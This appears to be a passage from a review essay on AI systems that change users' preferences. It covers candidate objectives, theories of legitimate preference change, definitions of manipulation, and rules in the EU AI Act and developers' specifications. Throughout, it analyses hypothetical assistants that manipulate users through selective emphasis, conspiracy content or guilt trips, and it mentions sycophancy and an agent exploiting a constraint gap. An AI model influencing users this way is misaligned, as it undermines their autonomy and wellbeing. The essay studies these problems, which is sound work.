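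These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, which allows for drift but not for influence. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop that condition and let an adversary choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. When there are three possible preferences and only two actions to signal them, the adversary can hold the players to getting half the rounds right, while the best policies in hindsight would get at least two thirds right. Over T rounds the shortfall is at least T/6, so the average shortfall per round never becomes negligible, however long they play.

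Unlike this adversary, an assistant that influences its user would push preferences towards ones it can satisfy. The benchmark would not reveal this, because it scores every policy on the preferences that actually occurred, using each round's preference for that round, as real-time reward does. An assistant that led its user to want the same easily supplied thing in every round could match the benchmark perfectly.

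Other recent work has mainly made assistance games larger or easier to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales them from about ten possible reward parameters to roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes an objective that the person knows and the robot does not. Even if watching Alice removed all of a machine's uncertainty, its designers would still have to choose which of her reward functions to maximise, a choice that a DR-MDP leaves open.

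## Is there an objective that permits good influence and rules out bad?

People go to tutors and therapists to change, so an objective that rules out all influence would rule out influence they want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives to see whether any allows this kind of influence but not the kind that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

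In the table, a "self" is the person in one cognitive state θ, and R_θ is the score that self gives to a step. Sums cover all H steps, and P₀ is a probability under the inaction policy. The system maximises the expected value of the formula for every objective except ParetoUD.

| Objective | Who grades | Formula | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Σ R_θₜ | Making the person easier to please raises the total |
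| Final reward | The person after the last step | Σ R_θ_H | Any influence counts as good if the person approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person before the first step | Σ R_θ₀ | It can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step | R_θₜ, for one step only | One-step influence still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves the person might have become without the system | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R_θ | It ignores what the person now wants, and can still favour influence |
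| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | Σ R_θₜ, using only policies that leave the probabilities of all sequences of θ as they are under inaction | It rules out good influence too |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self, θ* | Σ R_θ* | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self | At least as good as inaction for every θ, with no further gain possible for one self without a loss to another | A single self can block everything |

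### Grading by the preferences a person would have had anyway

The initial reward objective uses standards that people may have outgrown. The natural-shifts reward objective is meant to avoid this by using the standards people would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues consider their own 2022 penalty for recommenders and the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues closely related to it.

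Suppose that, without her assistant, Alice would have a 60% chance of no longer caring about her health by June. If she cares, she rates a salad 8 and a burger 2. If she doesn't, she rates them 3 and 9. The objective scores a June salad at 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and a burger at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2. The assistant therefore favours burgers in June even if Alice still cares about her health, because the formula doesn't include her actual views.

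Designers could restart the forecast from her present views at every decision, but this causes a different problem for Bob. If he has already become a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy content because it always scores the current step by the views he holds now. He would return to his natural views if the system did nothing for one step, but it never chooses inaction.

The objective also fails in two cases where initial reward fails. Neither Derek nor the reader in the clickbait example would have changed without the system, so the objective still favours making Derek a poet and serving the reader clickbait at every step. It also judges a tutor's work by the preferences of a pupil who never had any lessons, so it gives a new love of the subject no value in itself.

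### Ruling out all influence

Constrained real-time reward scores each step by the person's current views, but allows only policies under which those views change as they would if the system did nothing. This removes the incentive to make someone easier to please. The system can still be useful where its actions don't affect the person's cognitive state, for example by choosing the better written of two news stories. But in the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana, only inaction meets the condition.

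The condition is very strict, but it has a gap. Suppose Alice, left alone, has a 50% chance of losing interest in healthy food, and her local salad shop has an unrelated 50% chance of closing. An assistant could make her lose interest if the shop closes and keep her interested if it stays open. Her overall chance of losing interest is still 50%, so the policy can pass, even though the assistant decided the outcome in both cases. The chess agent that Armstrong and colleagues describe used a similar gap when it swapped two equally likely reward functions.

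Carroll and colleagues judged the best policies under each objective in five examples, while warning that readers may disagree with their judgements. They rated the policies under constrained real-time reward desirable in three examples and roughly acceptable in the other two, so the objective's failure does not appear in these results. The argument against it concerns products meant to change people, and Diana's trainer is the only such product among the five examples.

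### Choosing one correct judge

A designer who is sure which self is right can maximise that self's reward function, an objective called privileged reward. The designer might choose Bob's natural self and Diana's energised self. Some reward learning methods similarly treat inconsistent choices as the product of biases and try to infer the underlying preferences.

The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It starts from the worry that people's present wishes may be confused, ignorant or self-destructive. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it, a superintelligent system should instead work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), also requires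 the extrapolated wishes to converge.

Yudkowsky meant CEV for humankind as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person. An ideal Bob who knew that the conspiracy theories were false would presumably side with natural Bob, while an ideal Diana might side with her energised self. CEV could therefore treat the two cases differently even though their payoffs are identical.

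The difficulty is finding out what the ideal self wants, because nobody can ask ideal Bob and the system's prediction of his views would be hard to check. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* argues for an explicit target collected from people, because developers can audit it and trace unwanted behaviour back to it.

There may also be no single answer. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to picture AI as helping humanity discover a hidden goal. The same doubt applies to a single person. A better-informed Alice might choose comfort or health depending on what she learned and experienced while becoming better informed.

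Even a correct privileged reward function would not protect the real person from manipulation. An ideal Alice might conclude that the real Alice would be best off if she were frightened into eating well, and the real Alice's fear would lower the reward only if the ideal Alice minded it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* makes the related objection that a system following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. It proposes fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes cannot override. The honesty standard would rule out misleading Bob, whichever version of him evaluated the outcome. It would protect Alice less, because an assistant can soothe someone without saying anything false.

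### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between selves by requiring all of them to agree. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total that self θ gives to the policy and π₀ is inaction. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts only those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. The efficiency condition is needed because inaction always passes the first test, being exactly as good as itself.

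The first test generalises an idea from the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Richard Pettigrew pointed out in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge, and proposed that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction. Each showing of conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's reward by 110 compared with inaction, so ParetoUD rules out every policy with any chance of showing it. Influenced Bob would gain 200 from each showing, but ParetoUD doesn't let that gain offset natural Bob's loss.

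Tutoring can turn out differently. Suppose Nadia finds maths dull but has an exam to pass, and her tutor has five possible plans for the term. Lessons with puzzles would make her keen on maths. These invented totals show how Nadia would value each plan as she is now and if she became keen.

| Plan | Nadia now | Keen Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 20 | 10 |
| Exam practice | 45 | 25 |
| Puzzles | 40 | 70 |
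| Puzzles and exam practice | 50 | 65 |
| Competition problems | 10 | 90 |

Nadia's current self vetoes the competition problems because she would rather have no tutoring. The other plans pass, but both selves prefer puzzles with exam practice to either exam practice alone or no tutoring. This rules out the latter two, leaving puzzles with exam practice and puzzles alone. Both remaining plans change what Nadia likes, and ParetoUD allows this even though her two selves disagree about which of the five plans is best.

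An advantage of ParetoUD is that the selves' scores don't have to be on the same scale. If keen Nadia's totals were all a hundred times larger, ParetoUD would still accept the same two plans. But it gives no way to choose between them. The same problem arises in Carroll and colleagues' own example, where Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can talk Taylor into either. Every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD accepts both careers. It also doesn't account for how the system would persuade Taylor, unless the reward functions happen to penalise the form of persuasion.

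### Where the veto goes wrong

ParetoUD becomes more restrictive as the number of selves a system could produce grows, so a more persuasive system is likely to face more vetoes. Suppose Nadia's tutor could also humiliate her until she hated every lesson. This resentful Nadia would rate any tutoring as worse than no tutoring, and her veto would block all four teaching plans, even though none of them would produce her.

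The veto also protects whatever baseline designers choose. Suppose Bob's existing feed shows him conspiracy content at every step, and designers treat that feed as inaction. Influenced Bob scores the status quo at 1,000. Removing even one showing lowers that score by 200, so he vetoes the change and the feed stays as it is.

ParetoUD is not always cautious, either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is somewhat implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target, so his reward is −1 a day. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Drinking two units scores 0 by his original standards, the best possible score. It scores −5 by his anxious standards, but one unit would score even worse because it is further from his new target. All his selves therefore prefer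 the extra water, so ParetoUD recommends making him anxious.

He ends up at −5 a day when he could have stayed at −1. The veto doesn't prevent this because each self evaluates only how much he drinks, not the change from calm to anxious. This limit of the DR-MDP also stops natural Bob from objecting to conversion as such. Carroll and colleagues find the result hard to assess. It suggests that unanimous agreement among selves is weaker protection than it sounds, at least until reward functions can evaluate changes in the person.

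### How much the comparison proves

Carroll and colleagues show by example that each of the eight candidate objectives can fail. This doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail, and they don't claim that it does. They write only that a definitive notion of optimality may not be possible when preferences change.

Their argument from Bob and Diana applies to any rule that depends only on payoffs and transitions, not just to the eight objectives. But it won't persuade a reader who would leave Diana on the couch.

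The eight objectives compared are all rules about whose scores to count. None separately scores the means of influence, although the formalism allows a large class of objectives that do. An objective can depend on the whole course of events, including what the system told Bob and whether it was true. So the results are good evidence that designers can't escape the problem by finding a clever way to select or combine selves, but much weaker evidence against objectives that treat deception differently from teaching.

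The examples also don't show how often each objective would fail in practice. A maths tutor has a narrower range of effects on people than a general assistant, so its designers may be able to find an objective that works well enough. Keswani and colleagues suggest matching the method to the kind of change, for instance by reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using noise-tolerant training when answers merely fluctuate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it, and societies hold elections despite theorems showing that no voting rule is perfect. An AI system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an optimal rule.

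### Loosening the veto

ParetoUD would be less cautious if it let each self lose a little. With a tolerance of 110 points, natural Bob could no longer veto showing conspiracy content once in ten steps. But a trainer would need a tolerance of 1,100 points to nudge Diana every time, and that would also let the system show Bob conspiracy content throughout. ParetoUD would also lose the advantage of not needing a common scale, since 110 points means little without knowing how each self uses the numbers.

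Designers could instead give a veto only to the selves who would exist without the system. This would remove resentful Nadia's veto and still protect natural Bob, but it would not help Derek. He stays ambitious if left alone, so unhappy Derek would lose the veto that currently stops the assistant from making him a poet. Any other restriction on which selves get a veto also needs a justification, and designers can exclude selves because manipulation produced them only if they can already recognise manipulation.

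A designer who is unsure which objective is right might take a weighted average of several. Showing Bob conspiracy content at all ten steps scores −1,000 under initial reward, 800 under real-time reward and 1,000 under final reward, while inaction scores 100 under all three. With equal weights, constant influence averages about 267, so it beats inaction. If real-time and final reward share the remaining weight equally, initial reward needs more than about 42% of the total for inaction to score higher. The system could instead act only when acting scores higher than inaction under all three objectives. That protects Bob, but Diana's numbers are the same, so the system wouldn't influence her either.

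Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP but give up the veto. They say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which isn't quite right, because it fails the efficiency condition in Nadia's and Taylor's cases. Their broader complaint, that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real settings, is more persuasive. In their framework, the system maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole interaction, subject to limits on how it may change them. They call these limits meta-preferences. Besides the cap on total and one-step influence, there are four:

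- The system may not cause more than a set amount of conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- At the end, the person may not have more than a set amount of regret about what happened.
- Errors in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences may not grow on average.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

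This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because the model represents beliefs separately from preferences. Conspiracy content that misleads Bob violates the limit on factual errors, but a nudge to exercise doesn't have to. Nadia's puzzles would probably stay within the limit too.

Alice's case is harder. If the assistant soothes her without saying anything false, her wants and values may conflict less than before, and she will have no regrets at the end. The cap on influence may then be the only limit that stops the assistant. A cap tight enough to do so might also stop Nadia's tutor, unless designers measure the tutor's influence against a more permissive baseline, such as that of a human tutor.

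Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch and have not tested it in a working system. They acknowledge that the tolerances, the baseline, and the measures of conflict and regret all involve normative choices. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline suits preventing manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful path.

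## Which changes of preference are legitimate?

Leila, an accountant, has wanted for ten years to become an actor. She has taken evening classes and saved enough for a year at drama school. Whenever she brings up the plan, her AI assistant turns the conversation to the good things about her present job, because users rated replies like this highly during its training. It says nothing false. After six months she no longer wants to act. She spends the savings on a new kitchen and is glad she dropped the idea.

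Whether the assistant wronged her depends on facts that the scores of her earlier and later selves don't contain, as the cases of Bob and Diana suggested. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which facts matter.

### Weighing one self against another

Asking Leila both before and after would protect her, because she would have objected at the start. The simplest test for nudges would not protect her, because it asks only afterwards, when the assistant has already changed the values she judges by.

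Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a case in which asking someone both before and after a change still fails. Before adopting a child, a person assigns a value of 128 to being a parent and 120 to staying childless. After adopting, they would assign only 12 to being a parent and 8 to being childless. They prefer adopting at both times, yet adopting takes them from a life they would value at 120 to one they value at 12.

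Pettigrew's remedy comes from his earlier book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), which treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for the whole group, and should score each possible life by a weighted average of the scores given by the selves who live it. If the would-be parent gives three quarters of the weight to their present self, adopting scores 99 and staying childless scores 120, so a nudge to adopt fails this test.

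Here are some invented scores for Leila.

| Who gives the score | Life as an actor | Life as an accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Leila now | 50 | 30 |
| Leila later, if she pursues acting | 50 | 30 |
| Leila later, if the assistant talks her out of it | 10 | 80 |

Leila's life as an actor scores 50 whatever the weights, because her values wouldn't change. Her life as an accountant scores 30 by her present values and 80 by her later ones. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, the accountant's life averages 42.5, so the assistant should leave her ambition alone. With equal weights it averages 55, so talking her out of acting passes. The two lives tie when her later self gets 40% of the weight, and any more than that favours accountancy. Pettigrew also requires the change to pass with the weights she would choose afterwards, which it probably would, since the later Leila would presumably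 favour her own values.

Pettigrew suggests that every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that a self who benefits from an earlier self's sacrifices may owe that self extra weight. His example is Blandine, who gave up time with friends to practise music and to study for a job that would support it. She then lost interest in music, but her studies won her a place to read physics. Leila likewise bought her kitchen with money she had saved for drama school, so her earlier self, who wanted to act, still has a claim on her. But Pettigrew also allows people to give less weight to selves whose values seem alien to them.

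In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory strictly requires only that the weights on a person's values at different times add up to one. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but expects to prefer spending it on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Pettigrew favours Fernando's current values, partly because people are psychologically closer to their present selves. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. The same reasoning favours the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew's theory could also take moral quality into account, but somebody would still have to decide how much it counts. Burri nevertheless recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can offer much more.

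A further difficulty for AI systems is that the weighted average favours whoever changes people most thoroughly. If the assistant could get Leila to value accountancy at 180 instead of 80, accountancy would average 67.5 even with three quarters of the weight on her present self. The same problem arises in one of Pettigrew's own examples, where someone values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. He first says that approving a government nudge towards adoption seems the wrong verdict. Yet the nudge passes his final test by 38 to 12, and would pass with little more than 3% of the weight on the later self. Averaging also requires every self's scores to be on one scale, which ParetoUD did not require.

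Many people have never thought about such weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would choose weights that support it. Without that condition, he argues, governments could shape their citizens' goals, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He extends the worry to any actor with great power over someone's life. A friend who talked Leila out of acting would not raise this worry, but a company whose assistant has the same conversation with millions of people might.

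### How the change came about

Pettigrew's averages would be the same if Leila had given up acting after a year of failed auditions. Other philosophers think the history of a preference matters.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when people come to want less because they can't have more, through a process they neither control nor notice. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is available. If the assistant's remarks gradually made drama school feel out of reach, and Leila's wish to go faded as a result, Elster's account gives a reason to distrust her contentment. If she had instead decided that the ambition was making her miserable and asked for help in letting it go, that would have been character planning,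 even if she had ended up in the same kitchen.

Franklin and colleagues cite a related argument by Ben Colburn (2011) that people who were unaware of the process that produced a preference cannot correctly understand why they have it, which undermines their autonomy. On this view, learning and character planning are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

A strict test of origins would discredit many ordinary preferences, since few people know exactly why they love their work or their town. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies to the critics by arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner separates good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal of them. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love singing need not disown the singing because the injury led to it. Leila's new contentment could also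 pass this test if she still stood by it after learning how it arose. But somebody would have to tell her, and she would be appraising it after the assistant had already changed her.

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) focuses on the process by which values change. She argues that a change is typically illegitimate when it impairs the person's ability to determine how their values develop. In Leila's case, it therefore matters whether she heard reasons she could reject, could easily look elsewhere, and could have turned back. An assistant that mentions only the attractions of accountancy does badly on the first point.

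An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide whether Leila is better off acting. The test is also a matter of degree. A drama teacher who talks only about former pupils who became famous also narrows the information Leila bases her choice on, and few people would call every enthusiastic teacher's influence illegitimate. The test would be easier to apply to an assistant that isolates its users than to one that merely has a consistent slant.

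### Asking permission

Leila may also have views about losing her ambition. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) define a meta-preference as a preference about another preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film or hate exercise and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin consider other researchers' penalties and path-specific objectives unsatisfactory, because users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes to their preferences, and causal analysis alone can't identify which.

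They distinguish how people feel about a preference they have now from what they wish to prefer in the future. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Leila might accept losing her ambition through failed auditions but not through six months of gentle redirection, even if she sometimes wished the ambition would go away.

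Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Leila's assistant would have to tell her first that these conversations tend to make people less interested in changing careers. To do that, it would have to reliably predict a slow effect to which each conversation contributes very little.

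Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system that has to respect meta-preferences could also benefit from changing them. For example, the assistant could spend the spring teaching Leila to admire people who are realistic about their limits, and by summer she might gladly consent to being talked out of acting. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. Consulting her preferences about her meta-preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant could influence those too. Recording her meta-preferences before she first uses the assistant would prevent this tampering, but it would hold her to them even if she later changed her mind for good reasons, much as reward lock-in does.

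It is also unclear when to ask. Many theories equate a person's interests with what they would want after calm, informed reflection, but Franklin and colleagues point out that a person may not value calm or reflection. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Leila's wish to act is strongest when she leaves a theatre and weakest when she does her household accounts, a developer who defers to her calmer preferences has already favoured accountancy. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

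### Four marks of manipulation

If developers can't say which changes are good, they might at least rule out manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four marks in existing definitions:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
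- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Leila's assistant had an incentive to manipulate, but that doesn't prove it did, since a system may never learn to act on an incentive. An untrained system could also conceivably produce manipulative replies by chance, without any incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

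Without a requirement of intent, a single harmful reply that a system tried at random during training could count as manipulation. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Under one definition, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them according to the system's own model of the world, but such a model is hard to extract from a chat assistant. A more practical approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If Leila's assistant stopped praising accountancy to users who weren't swayed by praise, and found something else that swayed them, planning would be a better explanation than habit.

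Lawyers may be able to attribute intent without looking inside the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests basing it on the aims of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. The developer might then be held responsible for the effect on Leila even though no one planned to change her career.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably does. On their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated while fully aware of the influence. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips. Suppose the assistant had told Leila, every time, that going to drama school would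 be selfish towards her daughter. She could have seen what it was doing and still given in. It seems odd to call this coercion, since the assistant took no option away from her.

Definitions of manipulation also vary in what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective they don't know about. Leila knew that her assistant was cheerful about accountancy, but she didn't know that cheerfulness had earned it better ratings. Yet most users don't know how developers trained their assistants, and if that were enough to make influence covert, nearly all influence by AI would be covert.

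Judging an influence by whether it does harm raises the original dispute again, even though harm seems the most important mark of manipulation. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Leila now would say that she would have been better off as an actor, but Leila later would disagree. Some apparent manipulation also seems beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations because people rarely change the default.

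### Constraints on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these tests in Constructive Alignment, which treats alignment as controlling how a system influences the development of a person's preferences. They describe four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Leila's layers conflicted because she wanted comfort and security but thought of herself as an actor.

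In their extension of the DR-MDP, each step t has a world state xₜ, a layered preference state θₜ and a belief state bₜ. The system takes an action aₜ within an interaction structure mₜ, which covers how the product presents information and asks for input. Together these determine the probabilities of the next world, preferences and beliefs:

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

The separate term for interaction lets researchers ask whether what changed her was the assistant's replies or a screen that displayed a prompt each evening to name three good things about work.

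The system's target is R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole course of events τ. The system may pursue this target only within the five limits, which the table applies to Leila's case.

| Constraint | What it limits | Leila's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The sum over time of the conflict between layers, optionally with less weight on later conflict | Probably passes, because losing the ambition ends a conflict |
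| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the person's final preferences | Passes, because she is glad |
| Bounded influence | The distance from a baseline in expected preferences, both at each step and in total | Depends on the baseline and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Any expected increase in factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences | Depends on what she came to believe |
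| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options while the system is unsure what she wants | Counts against encouraging her to spend the savings |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the person judging the change has already been changed by it. Kanwal and Tran mention that the judgment could instead cover a longer period, but they choose the final moment for simplicity.

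Bounded influence compares averages, so it can miss large changes in preference. Suppose Leila's wish to act would stay at 5 out of 10 without the assistant. If the assistant were equally likely to push it to 0 or to 10, the expected value would still be 5, and the measured influence would be zero.

Epistemic integrity also allows some misleading emphasis. Suppose Leila has a 5% chance of making a living from acting but thinks it is 20%. If the assistant dwells on failures until she thinks it is 1%, her error falls from 15 percentage points to 4. This satisfies the constraint but leaves her too pessimistic. Empowerment might rule this out, but the paper gives no formula for it, so nobody can yet calculate whether a policy meets it.

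Constructive Alignment therefore makes the choice more explicit without resolving it. Kanwal and Tran say that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements, and that their five constraints are not uniquely correct. Being explicit is still somewhat useful, because two developers who disagree about Leila can argue about the baseline or the limit on influence, and an auditor could check a system against whatever they choose. The hardest judgement is in estimating R*, which combines objective flourishing with satisfied preferences, because this requires deciding how good Leila's life as an accountant is.

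Kanwal and Tran also propose making the requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. This advice is useful even without agreement on R*, since a translation tool with no memory needs much less scrutiny than an assistant someone confides in every evening.

### Rules that apply now

Legislators and developers have had to write rules without first settling which changes of preference are legitimate. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate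 ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances.

Leila did make a decision she would not otherwise have made, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman use incentive, intent and covertness to interpret which techniques are "purposefully manipulative", and her assistant clearly meets only the first. A court would also have to find that giving up acting harmed Leila, even though she is happy about it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that each instance of a platform's influence may only leave a load of laundry undone, while the total may be years of scrolling. No single conversation had much effect on Leila either. The ban is better suited to chatbots that trick people out of their savings than to ones that slowly change what people want.

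Developers' own rules cover more cases because they don't require proof of harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that its assistant Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This resembles a test for covert influence, though an open guilt trip could still break the rule against exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

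The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering, so it comes close to describing what happened to Leila. Her assistant may not have had an agenda, though, since it had only a tendency that ratings had reinforced.

Both companies' rules mainly restrict the means of influence and leave the user to decide between acting and accountancy. That fits Ammann's approach better than Pettigrew's, and it means the developer doesn't have to decide how to weight a user's different selves. But a written rule changes a model's behaviour only if training teaches the model to follow it. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later had to withdraw.
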